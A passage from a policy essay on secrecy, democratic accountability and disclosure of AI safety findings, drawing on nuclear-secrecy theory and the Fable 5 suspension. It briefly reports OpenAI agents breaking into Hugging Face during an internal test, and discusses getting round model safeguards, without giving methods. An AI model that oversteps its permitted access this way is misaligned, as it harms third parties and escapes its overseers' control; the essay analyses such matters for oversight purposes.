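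Justice Harry Blackmun agreed with the outcome but thought the Court had said more than it needed to. He stressed that secret projects still require an impact statement and that the military must release any unclassified parts it can separate out. McChesney (1982), in *Nuclear Weapons and "Secret" Impact Statements*, also thought the decision correct, and expected such complete secrecy to be very rare because most large military projects are too visible to deny. But McChesney worried that the ruling might discourage agencies from finding creative ways to inform the public when only part of a project had to stay secret. The hypothetical statement was one such way, and an AI developer could use it too, by describing the consequences of a safeguard failure without revealing whether it knew how to cause one.

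Courts have sometimes examined secret evidence themselves. McChesney describes the litigation over Project Cannikin, an underground test of a five-megaton warhead off Alaska, in which opponents sought government comments on the environmental danger. A judge examined disputed documents in private and ordered some of them released to the public. But when the opponents asked for a halt to the test, the appeals court would not override the President's judgement that national security outweighed the possible damage.

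### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

Undisclosed evidence also played a part in the US government's action against two Anthropic AI models in June 2026. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June, alongside Mythos 5, a version with fewer safeguards for a small number of trusted partners. On 12 June the government imposed export controls that barred foreign nationals from using either model. The order came from the Department of Commerce, according to The News International's *Fable 5 returns* (2026). Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone.

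The government's letter gave no details of its security concern, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic said it had received only verbal evidence of a narrow way around the model's safeguards, though it had seen a report it believed had prompted the order. It called the order a misunderstanding and said the demonstration it had reviewed revealed only a few minor, previously known software flaws.

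A fuller account appeared on 30 June, when the government lifted the controls. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) traces the order to a report by researchers at Amazon, who had got the model to identify several software flaws. In one case the model had also written code showing how to exploit a flaw, a detail missing from the first statement. Anthropic said every other model it tested, including some much weaker ones, could produce the same demonstration. It nevertheless trained a new filter that, by its own figures, blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time.

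Supporters of expert control can fairly call this a success. Officials acted three days after the release, a small group from the government, Amazon and Anthropic studied the evidence, and the government lifted the controls after 18 days. The Tech Portal's *Anthropic restores Claude Fable 5 after US lifts export controls* (2026) describes the episode as one of the first major cases of a commercial model going offline over national security, and a first attempt was unlikely to go smoothly. Anthropic also had an obvious interest in making the evidence look weak, and the government may have known more than it told the company.

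An outsider can't tell whether the order prevented any harm. Anthropic reports that the Commerce Department's testers, at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, found both the old and the new safeguards extraordinarily strong. If the old safeguards were that strong, the case for the suspension looks weaker, but this too is Anthropic's account. Telling citizens to trust the experts would not have helped them in June, because the experts disagreed.

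The lack of written detail is harder to defend. Fear of spreading the technique is a good reason to keep it from the public, but a weaker reason to keep it from Anthropic, which had to repair the safeguard. In its first statement, Anthropic said that governments should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a transparent process set out in statute.

### Dahl: who decides what risk is acceptable?

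In *Controlling Nuclear Weapons* (1985), the political scientist Robert Dahl disputed the idea that knowledge entitles people to authority. He called the rival to democracy guardianship, after the ruling class in Plato's *Republic*. FPIF's *Nuclear Weapons Are Not Only a Threat to Our Survival but Democracy* notes that guardianship conflicts with political equality because it assumes that only a small minority is qualified to govern. Dahl's guardians would need moral knowledge of what the public good is, instrumental knowledge of how to achieve it, and the will to pursue it.

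Weapons experts have some of the instrumental knowledge needed for decisions about nuclear strategy. A physicist may know what a warhead would do to a city, but her training gives her no special authority on whether threatening the city is right, or how much risk of accidental war is worth running to deter an enemy. Because these decisions also depend on such judgments, Dahl denied that technical knowledge could entitle anyone to make them alone.

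The repair of Fable 5 involved such a choice. Anthropic says that the new filter blocks harmless requests more often during routine coding. No test can show how much everyday usefulness people should give up for a smaller chance of misuse. Anthropic has also proposed scoring each method of bypassing a model's safeguards by how much capability it adds, how many tasks it works for, how easy it is to use and how easy it is to find. Experts are the right people to work out the scores, but they have no special claim to decide what score justifies withdrawing a model from hundreds of millions of people.

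The guardians' best answer is for the public, or its representatives, to set a limit on risk in advance, and for cleared experts to judge whether a particular model stays within it. In the invented case, the model adds two successes a year if none of the novices finds the way around the safeguard, and 20 if they all do. If the public will accept up to five, the experts can apply that limit without revealing that the weakness exists.

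This is a good answer as long as the experts know how many novices will find the way round. Suppose they think it could be anywhere from 10% to 30%. At 10%, the model adds about four successes and stays within the limit, but at 30% it adds about seven and exceeds it. The experts must then decide how cautious to be on the public's behalf, a choice Dahl said they had no special right to make. Guardians can hand that choice to elected officials with clearance, who claim authority from the voters rather than from moral expertise. Dahl's objection has much less force against these officials, but voters still can't see what the officials decide.

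### Scarry: consent and the power to destroy

Elaine Scarry's argument in *Thermonuclear Monarchy* (2014) would apply even to a wise and well-advised decision-maker. She argues that earlier wars needed the consent of many people. A legislature had to declare war and large numbers of soldiers had to agree to fight it, so legislators and soldiers could hold back a war by refusing. Nuclear weapons allow one leader to kill millions without asking anyone. Scarry considers this incompatible with the US Constitution, which gives Congress the power to declare war, and with government by consent more generally.

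Secrecy makes the concentration of power worse. The Loop's *The democratic cost of nuclear weapons* describes how a small group of military, scientific and bureaucratic experts makes everyday policy in nuclear-armed states, while governments hide basic facts such as the weapons' cost and the risk of accidents. A parliament that doesn't know these facts can hardly debate them. *The Arsenal and the Ballot Box* adds that nuclear weapons threaten people far beyond the borders of the states that own them, so no national government can give a say to everyone affected. The Fable 5 order raised a milder form of the same problem because it was aimed at foreign nationals, who couldn't vote for the government that issued it.

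The guardians can answer that Scarry's complaint is about who may launch the weapons, not who may know how they work. Congress could insist on voting before any nuclear strike and still keep every warhead design secret. Publishing the designs would give citizens no control over their own leader, and it might help other leaders acquire the same power. The guardians can also say that a president under attack may have only minutes to respond and can't wait for a vote.

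Scarry would reply that a democracy should not keep a weapon that leaves no time for consent. She wants to get rid of such weapons, whereas the guardians assume the weapons will exist and ask who should manage them. The guardians' argument from secret evidence is therefore weakest when the decision is whether to build a dangerous system. Nobody has yet tested the system or found a way around its safeguards, so much of the evidence that would later justify secrecy does not exist.

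## The case for publishing almost everything

Guardians and most of their critics agree that hiding dangerous findings makes the public safer, but disagree about who should then decide. Supporters of openness argue that secrecy usually makes the public less safe, because it shuts out people who could spot a mistake along with those who might do harm. They want society to publish nearly everything it learns about a dangerous technology and to require anyone who wants an exception to justify it.

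### How secret programmes go wrong

The engineer Arthur Kantrowitz (1989) made this argument in *The Weapon of Openness*, an essay titled after a phrase of the physicist Niels Bohr. He used "openness" to mean public access to the information needed for public decisions. He accepted that openness also informs a country's enemies, but argued that in a long peacetime rivalry over military technology, an open country gains more from it than its enemies do.

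Kantrowitz took from the philosopher Karl Popper the idea that science advances by trying out conjectures and eliminating errors, and he thought secrecy slowed both. Someone with a strange new idea usually has to win support outside an organisation before her superiors will listen, and in a secret project she can't. People can correct an ordinary error without embarrassing anyone important, but powerful people protect what Kantrowitz called "cherished" errors for the sake of prestige, politics or money. Critics in open science attack these errors in journals and at meetings, while a critic in a secret project has to win a political fight, often against her own boss.

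The 90% figure in the invented case could easily become an error that the developer is reluctant to correct. Suppose the developer's staff tested the safeguard only against clumsy attacks, and the head of safety has already given the figure to the board. A junior colleague who notices the problem has good reason to keep quiet, but an outsider who could read how the test worked would not.

Kantrowitz also argued that secret programmes deteriorate as people learn to protect their budgets and careers with secrecy and others copy what works. He cited President Reagan's 1982 order on classified information, which forbade officials to classify anything to hide crimes, inefficiency or embarrassment, and he read that list as a short guide to how officials misuse secrecy. He thought secrecy could work well for a short time, because people in a new organisation set up in an emergency have not yet learned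 these habits. That would explain why the Manhattan Project succeeded, but it also makes the project a poor guide to permanent secrecy.

Kantrowitz's evidence was thin, and he admitted that researchers like him start with a bias towards openness. His best example was cryptography. Bobby Inman, a former director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which makes and breaks codes for the US government, had objected to academic research on codes. The agency feared that a handful of mathematicians with no access to its secrets would show other countries that their codes were weak. Kantrowitz replied that if so few outsiders could find what large secret agencies abroad had missed, they could also find what the NSA had missed.

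This reply is clever, but while secret organisations plausibly correct their mistakes slowly, it is hard to show that they get steadily worse. After decades of working in secret, the NSA still seems to have known about differential cryptanalysis, a powerful method of attacking codes, years before academics published it. Private companies also develop most of their products in secret without obvious decay.

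Kantrowitz did not want to publish weapon designs. For the Strategic Defense Initiative, Reagan's planned missile shield, he accepted that the designs of decoy warheads should stay secret. But he wanted separate, unclassified research into the science of telling decoys from real warheads, so that the public could judge whether the shield might work. An AI equivalent would be university researchers who test what publicly available models help novices to do. They could not leak a developer's secrets, because they would never have learned them, but they might still discover something dangerous themselves.

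### A regulation that nobody can read

Senator Daniel Patrick Moynihan, who led a commission on government secrecy in the 1990s, argued against secrecy before a Senate committee, calling it a form of regulation (Moynihan 1997, *Testimony of Senator Daniel Patrick Moynihan*). Unlike most regulation, it governs what citizens may know rather than how they behave. In the 1930s, American lawyers complained that agencies were making rules with the force of law that the public could not read. Congress responded with a 1935 law on publishing the rules and a 1946 law on the procedure for making them. Secrecy remained a separate system, in which citizens do not know what information is being kept from them.

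People harmed by a bad regulation normally help to correct it, as builders do when they complain about a building code that is too strict. But people harmed by an overly strict secrecy rule may never find out, so the rule can grow for years without opposition. Moynihan reported roughly 400,000 new Top Secret designations in 1995. He also thought that officials would guard the important secrets better if they had fewer secrets to keep.

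California's transparency law allows the kind of regulation Moynihan described, because a developer can omit a test result from a summary without saying so.

One difficulty with Moynihan's view is that its supporters and critics can't argue on equal terms. In *D.C. Confidential*, a review of Moynihan's history of American secrecy, Berlinski (2016) observes that anyone who could rebut him by revealing a secret vital to national security would, one hopes, stay silent. The public therefore hears about secrets that turned out to be silly but seldom about those that prevented a disaster. Moynihan could accept this, since he thought secrecy was sometimes "terribly necessary" and wanted a statute to limit it.

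### Defences that survive exposure

Cryptographers have a rule for deciding which secrets to depend on. In 1883 the Dutch linguist Auguste Kerckhoffs published six principles for military codes. The second was that a system should cause no trouble if an enemy steals it, so only the key, the setting that locks and unlocks a particular message, has to stay secret. The third was that keys should be easy to change.

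Petitcolas (2023), in *Kerckhoffs' Principle*, argues more generally that every secret in a security system is a possible point of failure, so designers should keep secrets few and easy to replace. An army can issue a new key if it loses one, but if its security depends on the design of its code machine, it has to replace every machine once the enemy captures one. Relying on attackers' ignorance of the design is known as "security through obscurity".

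Kerckhoffs's principle does not oblige anyone to publish their designs. As Petitcolas also points out, designers need only assume, while they work, that the enemy will know the method. But a company can't sensibly claim both that a defence is strong and that a general description would ruin it.

Some AI defences fit this rule better than others. A company can protect a model's files with encryption and passwords, which it can change after a leak. A filter that blocks dangerous requests has no key to change, and anyone who learns which requests it misses can use that knowledge until the company retrains it. Anthropic had a new filter ready for Fable 5 within 18 days of the government's order, so a company can replace a filter, though far more slowly than a password.

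### Secrecy with a deadline

Software engineers face a similar problem whenever someone finds a security flaw. Publishing it helps attackers, while telling only the manufacturer lets the manufacturer ignore it. Their usual compromise is coordinated vulnerability disclosure. CERT/CC's *The CERT Guide to CVD in a Nutshell*, by an American centre that helps to coordinate such reports, describes the process without setting a fixed time limit. Project Zero, a team at Google that looks for flaws in widely used software, does set one. With such a limit, the process has four steps:

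1. **Private report.** The finder tells the manufacturer about the flaw, or tells a coordinator if the manufacturer doesn't respond.
2. **Fixed deadline.** The finder sets a date for publication. Project Zero allows 90 days.
3. **Repair.** The manufacturer confirms the flaw, decides how urgent it is, and writes and tests a patch.
4. **Publication.** The public learns about the flaw and how to fix it. If the patch is ready in time, Project Zero allows 30 days for users to install it before releasing the details. If the manufacturer misses the deadline, the team publishes anyway.

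In July 2025 Project Zero began a trial in which it announces, within about a week of reporting a flaw, which product is affected and when the deadline expires (Willis, 2025). iTnews' *Google's Project Zero to make faster vulnerability announcements* explains that, until the deadline, the team withholds technical details that would help an attacker. Google Project Zero's *Reporting Transparency*, the public list of these announcements, shows flaws that the team reported to Apple on 30 October 2026 with a deadline of 28 January 2027. Anyone can see that an undisclosed flaw exists, who is responsible for fixing it and when the secrecy should end.

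The process allows for the guardians' point that early publication can help attackers. CERT/CC warns that announcing a flaw without a remedy may give attackers the advantage until one arrives. But the process also reflects the view that secrecy weakens over time. A leak becomes more likely as more people learn about the flaw and as the wait grows longer, and if one person can find a flaw, someone else can too. Attackers already using the flaw is usually a reason to publish sooner.

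The deadline also means that publication goes ahead even if the manufacturer objects or never replies. Repairs cost money, and a company can put them off indefinitely if its customers don't know they are at risk.

All this depends on someone being able to fix the flaw in time, and AI is making that harder even for ordinary software. Anthropic knew of patches for only about one in eight of the flaws it had reported. If everyone who found a flaw held strictly to the 90-day disclosure deadline, many flaws would become public while users were still exposed.

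### Openness about AI models

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* applies this approach to AI. Governor Gavin Newsom had asked for advice on regulating AI, and the report appeared three months before the state enacted its transparency law. In it, Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) argue that developers can publish general details about a model's risks without undermining security, especially if other models have already shown the same risks. They recommend that anyone who finds a specific vulnerability warn those who can fix it before telling the public. They add that experience in computer security strongly suggests security through obscurity will not work for AI.

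They also deny that the industry is already so open that more openness must reduce security. They cite a 2024 index in which major developers scored an average of 47% for openness about risks and 31% for openness about how they reduce those risks. Companies could therefore probably publish much more before revealing anything dangerous. This argument is persuasive for error rates and descriptions of tests, but weaker where even a general statement would reveal a new danger. The Frontier Model Forum would sometimes withhold such statements for that reason.

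The condition about other models contains the marginal-risk argument, which supporters of openness often use. According to this argument, the risk of a disclosure depends on how much it would add to what a determined person could already learn from textbooks, search engines and other AI models. If it would add very little, secrecy deprives the public of evidence without depriving attackers of anything useful. Anthropic argued along these lines when it said that much weaker models could reproduce the demonstration behind the Fable 5 order.

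The comparison is sensible, but it can mislead in two ways. Publishing information that is already available can still add risk by drawing attention to it, which is an attention hazard. Small increases in risk also accumulate. If ten companies each release a model slightly more dangerous than the last, each can truthfully say it added little, though together they may have added a lot. Comparing every release with the same fixed starting point would avoid this second problem.

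A more commercial argument for openness came in July 2026. Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model, the numbers that make it work, and run or modify the model on their own computer. Kimi K3, an open-weight model from China, had come close to the best American systems, and technology companies feared that the US government would restrict such releases. More than 270 companies and organisations signed Microsoft's letter against restrictions, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026) names Nvidia, Meta, Google and OpenAI among the signatories and calls Anthropic the most prominent holdout.

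Most of the letter is about cost, competition and customers' control of their own data, and many of the signatories would profit from open models, so the number of signatures is weak evidence about safety. But the signatories also claim that closed models can "fail in ways that outsiders cannot detect", which bears directly on secrecy. For example, nobody outside Anthropic can see how often the nuclear-query classifier fails in real conversations. Researchers could test an open-weight model directly, without waiting for the company to publish results.

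The law firm Mishcon de Reya thinks an incident that month also counts against closed models. During an internal test of their hacking ability, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and according to its own incident report, OpenAI discovered on 20 July that its agents were probably responsible. Keeping a model closed doesn't guarantee that its developer controls it. But outsiders would have needed to know what OpenAI was doing with the model inside the company, and publishing the weights would not have told them.

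Publishing evidence about a model and publishing the model itself are separate choices. Bommasani and colleagues note that people often confuse them, though developers of open-weight models have also tended to disclose more. Someone could want every test result published and still oppose releasing the weights, since the weights give an attacker the capability as well as the evidence. Bostrom's *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* considers several kinds of openness, including openness about safety techniques and capabilities. He expected more openness to be mostly beneficial in the short term but found its later effects complex.

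### When there is no patch

The closest biological equivalent of a software patch is a vaccine, which takes far longer to develop and distribute. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, raises this difficulty in the company's reply to the open-weights letter. He doubts that giving everyone powerful models will help defenders more than attackers. He fears that a capable model might help someone create a biological weapon quickly, while the defence would take years even in the best case.

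Amodei runs a company that sells closed models, so he has an interest in this conclusion. He also says he opposes a ban on open weights and that testing before release should settle whether his fear is justified. Even if he is wrong about what models can do, he is right that coordinated disclosure depends on a repair being available.

In the invented case, suppose that 10% of the novices would find the way round the safeguard by themselves, that 50% would use it if someone published it, and that any repair takes three months and works completely. The table gives the model's approximate number of extra successes.

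| What happens to the weakness | First year | Each later year |
|---|---|---|
| It stays secret and nobody repairs it | 3.8 | 3.8 |
| The developer hears privately, repairs it in three months, and then the finder publishes it | 2.5 | 2 |
| The finder publishes it at once and the developer repairs it in three months | 4.3 | 2 |
| The finder publishes it after three months, but no repair is possible | 9.2 | 11 |

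If the developer can repair the weakness, even immediate publication does less harm over two years than permanent secrecy. If no repair is possible, the deadline only postpones the harm, and publication nearly triples successes in every later year. The 50% is a guess, and whether real attackers learn so readily from publications is disputed. But any increase would make the last row worse than the first.

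Supporters of openness can reply that even when the biology can't be repaired, something else often can, such as the filter on a closed model. If a user gets round the filter, the company can retrain it, and coordinated disclosure works much as it does for software. The developer of an open-weight model can't do this for copies that people have already downloaded. The July letter concedes that released weights are beyond the developer's control. It argues that defenders need models as capable as the attackers', but its example is cybersecurity, where defenders can often act within days.

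They can also follow Kantrowitz's treatment of decoys and publish the general finding while withholding the design. Once a government learns that a model gives novices dangerous help, it can start buying vaccines and improving disease surveillance without the public learning what that help is. Early warning is especially valuable when defences take years to build. Citizens could also learn how the developer ran the test, how much the model helped and how often the safeguards failed.

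These replies support publishing most of what a citizen would need in the invented case. They also support publishing the way around the safeguard once the developer has repaired the safeguard. They don't support publishing a biological method that has no remedy, whether after 90 days or ten years, or releasing the weights of a model that can supply such a method. Such material has to be an exception to openness with no automatic end date, and a company could misuse that exception to hide a botched test.

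## The case for public rules about what may be kept secret

A biological method with no remedy may have to stay secret indefinitely, and someone has to decide what belongs in that exception. The public could make the rules for that decision without seeing the secrets, rather than leaving it to cleared experts as guardianship would. Citizens and their representatives would argue openly about what kinds of information anyone may withhold, for how long and under whose supervision. Developers and officials would then apply the rules to particular facts.

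### Kant and Sidgwick on hidden principles

In *Perpetual Peace* (1795), Immanuel Kant proposed a test for political conduct. An action that affects other people's rights is wrong if the person acting has to keep the principle behind it secret. One of his examples, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Publicity* (2005) discusses, is a large state that means to absorb any small neighbour whose land divides its own. If it announced this principle, the small states would unite against it, which Kant took as a sign that the principle was unjust.

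The test applies to principles, so it allows secrecy about particular actions. If police announced the date of a raid on the mafia, the suspects would escape, but that doesn't make the raid unjust, and police can openly defend a rule that lets them keep such dates secret. Similarly, an AI developer could defend a rule of withholding the details of a weakness until it has repaired it, but it could hardly announce a rule of withholding any result that might delay a release.

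Passing the test proves little, and Kant meant it only to detect wrong principles. A despot whom nobody can resist could announce unjust plans and still carry them out. The test is also hypothetical, so an official can apply it in her head. The political theorist Rahul Sagar, in *On Combating the Abuse of State Secrecy*, warns that officials who are convinced they are right will almost always conclude that the public would agree.

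Henry Sidgwick came close to the opposite view in *The Methods of Ethics* (1874). As a utilitarian, he judged actions by their consequences, and he thought some do good only while they are rare. A particular lie might help, but if everyone accepted that lying is sometimes right, people would lie far too often. It could therefore be right to do in secret what would be wrong to do openly. Sidgwick added that this opinion about secrecy "should itself be kept comparatively secret". The philosopher David Luban calls this position conspiratorial utilitarianism.

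If a developer hides the fact that it keeps some results secret, nobody outside the company can notice if it begins to use secrecy to cover up botched tests, or check whether the secrecy does any good. Attention hazards still make Sidgwick's reasoning tempting for AI, because people may look harder for a result once they know that a developer is hiding it, and hiding the practice could then lower the risk.

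### Thompson's dilemma

Political theorist Dennis Thompson's *Democratic Secrecy* (1999) treats secrecy as a conflict within democracy. Citizens can judge policies and hold officials to account only if they know what the officials are doing, but some policies that citizens want would fail, or work less well, if officials made them public. Police can't infiltrate a gang after naming their agents, and a government that announces a devaluation in advance gives people a reason to sell the currency first.

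Thompson's answer is "second-order publicity about first-order secrecy", which Mokrosinska (2022) quotes and then criticises in *Necessary but Illegitimate*. Under this rule, officials may hide the content of a policy if they admit that they are hiding something and defend the practice in public. Thompson and Amy Gutmann set out what this requires in *Democracy and Disagreement* (1996). Officials may keep the details of a policy secret but not the policy itself, and they may not conceal that the details are secret. Citizens must have a chance to decide beforehand whether the policy is justified, and to review the details afterwards.

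Unmarked police cars satisfy these conditions fairly well. Drivers know that the police use them, and voters could elect a government that would ban them, without anyone needing a list of number plates. Google's Project Zero does something similar by announcing that a flaw exists and when it will publish the details. California's redaction rules satisfy the conditions only partly. Legislators debated the rules openly, but the rules don't cover results that a developer leaves out of a summary.

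Second-order publicity also requires a public that can reject rules about secrecy. Gutmann and Thompson want citizens to deliberate about whether secrecy is necessary and in what form. A company that posts a redaction policy on its website usefully discloses that it keeps secrets, but nobody outside the company has agreed to the policy or had the chance to reject it.

### How deep a secret is

In *Deep Secrecy* (2010), the legal scholar David Pozen calls a secret deep if outsiders don't suspect it exists, and shallow if they know that someone is withholding something. Most secrets fall somewhere in between. Pozen measures a secret's depth by how many people know of it, what sorts of people they are, how much they know and how soon they learn it.

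The same secret can be shallow by some of the four measures and deep by others. The Manhattan Project was shallow in that many people worked on it, but deep in that most of them knew little about it and the public found out late.

In the invented case, the way round the safeguard is a deep secret if only the developer's own engineers know of it. Telling 20 more engineers would add no check on the company and would make an accidental leak more likely. Telling one outside reviewer would add only one person who might leak the secret, and she would have no stake in the product. But if she heard only after the release, she could no longer affect the decision to release. A public rule can therefore do a lot of good by specifying who must know and how early, even if it keeps the total number small.

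### Expiry, partial disclosure and review

Thompson and other democratic theorists have considered several ways to make secrecy compatible with accountability. Sagar examines three of them and finds fault with each.

Secrecy can have a time limit. Jeremy Bentham argued that the harm from publishing a secret eventually ends, whereas the public always benefits from being able to judge its officials. But nobody can reliably predict when the harm will end, and Bentham himself thought that defence and foreign relations hardly allowed a time limit. The officials whom a release might embarrass, or their political allies, often decide when it is safe. They can also destroy the records first, as some did during the Iran-Contra affair of the 1980s, when American officials secretly sold arms to Iran. Even an honest review may come too late. If citizens learn in five years that a developer should never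 have released the weights of a dangerous model, they can punish the people responsible but can't recall the copies already downloaded.

Officials can disclose part of a secret by giving the general policy and the reasons for hiding the rest. But those reasons may be too general for anyone to assess. Sagar's example is the American intelligence budget, the size of which officials had refused to reveal for decades. William Colby, a former director of the CIA, told Congress that even a single figure would start a debate about what it included and why it had changed, and that the debate would soon expose the agencies' activities. But in 2007, the year Sagar's article appeared, Congress required the government to publish the total, and the government has published it every year since. Officials had probably overestimated the harm disclosure would do, and the public rule corrected that mistake.

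General rules also leave the hardest judgements to the people who know the details. In *Political Ethics and Public Office* (1987), Thompson admitted that it is difficult to show objectively that a particular case falls under a general rule, and that nothing can replace examining the particulars. A law might allow developers to withhold anything that would give an attacker "significant" help. Even if citizens debated that word for months, a developer would still have to decide whether it covered a test result the public had never seen.

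The third method is review by representatives, who examine secrets on the public's behalf but depend on the executive to tell them what there is to examine. Most members of the Senate Intelligence Committee learned about President George W. Bush's warrantless wiretapping programme from the press. Judges have been able since 1974 to decide for themselves whether classified documents should stay secret, but they seldom feel competent to do so. A 1992 study that Sagar cites found that they had upheld the government's refusal to release documents in nearly every one of hundreds of cases.

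### Sagar: the overseers have secrets too

A legislature could correct some of these faults, for instance by forcing officials to share information or setting up specialist courts. Sagar's main objection is that the problem would remain even if such reforms worked perfectly.

An ordinary committee of legislators is trustworthy largely because any member who spots an abuse can tell the public. Alexander Hamilton relied on this in *The Federalist* when he argued that at least one legislator would be sharp enough to detect a conspiracy and honest enough to report it. But a committee that reviews secrets can't let each member decide alone what to reveal, so it needs a rule such as majority voting. Citizens then have to fear that the committee, instead of the executive, will abuse its control over secrets. A majority from the president's party may help him hide his mistakes, while a majority from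 the other party may expose embarrassing but necessary decisions or hide information that makes its own side look bad.

Sagar thinks an independent regulator would have the same problem. It would have to apply general rules to secret facts, which takes judgement, and citizens couldn't tell whether it had judged fairly or in its own interest. They could appoint someone to oversee the regulator, but that person would work in secret too.

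He also doubts that citizens can settle the principles and leave only the facts to others. Suppose a country needs a natural resource that it could obtain by negotiation or by force. A citizen might accept less of it for the sake of peace, but support force if negotiation would yield almost nothing. She can't apply this principle without knowing how the negotiations stand, and the government may keep that secret. Likewise, a citizen may want AI developers to withhold a finding only if publishing it would cause serious harm, but the developers know much more than she does about whether it would.

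According to Sagar, democracies rely in practice on leaks. When an official gives a journalist evidence of wrongdoing, exposure no longer depends on the good faith of the person keeping the secret. But Sagar thinks leaks are a poor basis for oversight. A government can't make them legal without authorising some of its employees to reveal what it has authorised others to conceal. Leakers usually stay anonymous, so readers can't easily judge their motives, and nobody elected them or the journalists. His best hope is that rival journalists will expose one another's errors. He leaves open whether leaks do more harm than good.

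Sagar shows that no chain of secret overseers can give citizens full assurance, but adding overseers can still reduce the risk of a cover-up. If two reviewers each have a 30% chance of covering up an abuse, and they act independently, the chance that both do so is 9%. Sagar could answer that citizens can't verify that independence, and if the same company picked both reviewers, the true figure might be close to 30%. But a public rule can make independence more likely by requiring different bodies to appoint the reviewers.

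Secrets about AI models are also easier to check than secrets about espionage. Sagar concedes that independent regulators suit domestic policy better, because outsiders have enough information to assess their fairness. Once a developer has released a model, researchers can attack its safeguards themselves. If they quickly find a weakness that the reviewers had called hard to discover, people will have reason to trust the reviewers less. Outside researchers can't run this check on a model that the company uses only internally.

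### Mokrosinska: necessary does not mean legitimate

Governments often defend secrecy as necessary, either for good decision-making or for the safety of the state. Mokrosinska's *Secrecy, Democracy, Necessity* (Blog of the APA, 2026) gives an example of each defence. The British government refused to release minutes of the Cabinet's discussions of military action in Iraq, saying that effective Cabinet government required secrecy. The Polish government, citing the safety of the state, would neither confirm nor deny that the CIA had run secret prisons in Poland.

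The political philosopher Dorota Mokrosinska accepts that secrecy may sometimes be necessary but denies that this makes it legitimate. Her argument has four steps:

1. A government has authority to do something only if it can give a justification in advance, under principles that limit its power.
2. Citizens' right to hold their government to account comes from their equality and their right to govern themselves. Officials can't cancel it whenever doing so would bring large enough benefits.
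3. A rule might let officials override the right once some threshold of danger has been reached. But a new emergency can always arise that the rule did not foresee, and officials can then claim that necessity requires them to go beyond the rule. A limit that gives way whenever officials plead necessity is not a limit.
4. Necessity therefore can't authorise secrecy in advance.

Necessity can at most vindicate secrecy afterwards, an idea Mokrosinska takes from the philosopher David Owen. A community may look back on an act its principles did not permit and find no reason, all things considered, to regret it. The act remains unjustified, and nobody may cite it as a precedent.

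She also uses this argument against Thompson. Even if citizens debate a secret practice openly and agree that it is necessary, their permission rests on necessity, so on her view it gives officials no authority, however good the debate was.

The British case supports her third step. Ministers had used a veto meant for "exceptional circumstances", and the Information Commissioner, an independent regulator, warned that they would always use it on the most significant minutes, so the public might have to wait 30 years to read any of them. He could give this warning only because ministers had to use the veto openly. Second-order publicity made it possible to notice the exception growing and object, although it did not stop the growth.

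Mokrosinska's second step, which extends to secrecy an argument that Alon Harel and Assaf Sharon made about torture, is more doubtful. A decent state plausibly should not even write a rule for when torture is allowed, but it is much less plausible that a state wrongs its citizens by writing a rule that lets a developer hide a security flaw for 90 days. *Democracy Beyond Disclosure* (Bruno 2017), a dissertation that Thompson supervised, treats duties of openness as qualified from the start and argues that the ideals behind them also permit concealment in some settings. If that is right, a developer that withholds a dangerous detail under a public rule has not overridden anyone's unconditional right and does not need to plead necessity as an excuse. The danger that exceptions will grow is real on either view.

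Mokrosinska argues that secrecy can be legitimate because people often accept laws they haven't read as binding when a legislature with the proper authority passed them. An official with proper authority could likewise make a binding decision whose content is secret, as long as she respects citizens' basic rights and the rule of law. But citizens must know that the secret exists, because otherwise nobody can demand scrutiny of it. Only shallow secrets, not deep ones, can meet this condition. On this account the Manhattan Project, which Schoenfeld defended as necessary, lacked democratic authority, even if events vindicated it.

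In practice this brings her close to Thompson, since both require the public to know that officials are keeping a secret. Her account also reveals a gap in the case of AI, because a company has no political authority of its own and its decision to hide a danger from the public would need to rest on a law.

### Navaie's procedure for AI research

*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (Keivan Navaie, July 2026) proposes a code of conduct for AI safety research, with detailed rules for withholding results. Researchers would publish by default. Navaie compares them to drug companies, which publish the plans and side effects of their trials but not how they make the drug. For anything too dangerous or commercially sensitive to publish, he offers a "disclosure ladder" with four levels. The right-hand column applies the ladder to the invented case.

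| Level | What researchers release | In the invented case |
|---|---|---|
| L0: public | Code, data, test methods and overall results | The 200 attempts, the 5%, the 15% and the 90% |
| L1: public with redactions | The same material without dangerous details, and a logged reason for the cuts | An account of how the developer tested the safeguard, without the attack that worked |
| L2: controlled access | Sensitive material, for vetted outsiders who accept conditions | The way round the safeguard, for two outside testers |
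| L3: delayed release | The existence of the material and the reason for delay now; the material itself once the risk has fallen | The way round the safeguard, after the developer has repaired it |

Someone must decide which level applies, and Navaie worries that without a procedure for this, the exception for hazardous information would become a cover for selective secrecy. He proposes that a committee approve each restriction. It would include at least the lead researcher, an independent safety reviewer and an outside expert in the subject. If the relevant knowledge is proprietary, a company could replace the outside expert with its own safety team, but it would still need a named external reviewer for any claim that a method reduces catastrophic risk. If the results would help justify releasing a model, he asks for a standing body that keeps minutes, like the boards that review the ethics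 of medical experiments.

The committee must complete and sign a form with five parts. In the invented case it might read as follows:

1. **Threat.** Up to 200 novices a year could use the weakness to get the model's help with a harmful task.
2. **Likelihood and harm.** About 10% of them would find the weakness unaided, in which case the model adds 3.8 successes a year. If the developer published the method and 50% used it, the model would add 11.
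3. **Ways to reduce the risk.** The developer can publish its figures without the method, let outsiders confirm them, and repair the safeguard within three months.
4. **Level of disclosure.** L2 now, then L3.
5. **Review.** In three months, or as soon as the outside testers confirm the repair.

If any part is missing, that alone is a reason to refuse the restriction. The public doesn't see the completed form. It sees an entry in a log, which must at least give the level, the review date, the categories of material withheld and the names of the committee members who signed. Navaie also asks for the reason and for who has access. With invented names and dates, a citizen might read this:

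| Log entry | 1 February 2027 |
|---|---|
| Material withheld | A method of getting round the model's safeguard; records of the tests that found it |
| Level | L2 (controlled access), then L3 (delayed release) |
| Reason | Publication before repair would help people misuse the model |
| Who has access | The developer's safety staff; two outside testers; the committee |
| Review | 1 May 2027, or earlier if the outside testers confirm the repair |
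| Signed | Ruth Lindqvist, chair and independent safety reviewer; Daniel Okafor, lead researcher; Mei Tanaka, outside expert |

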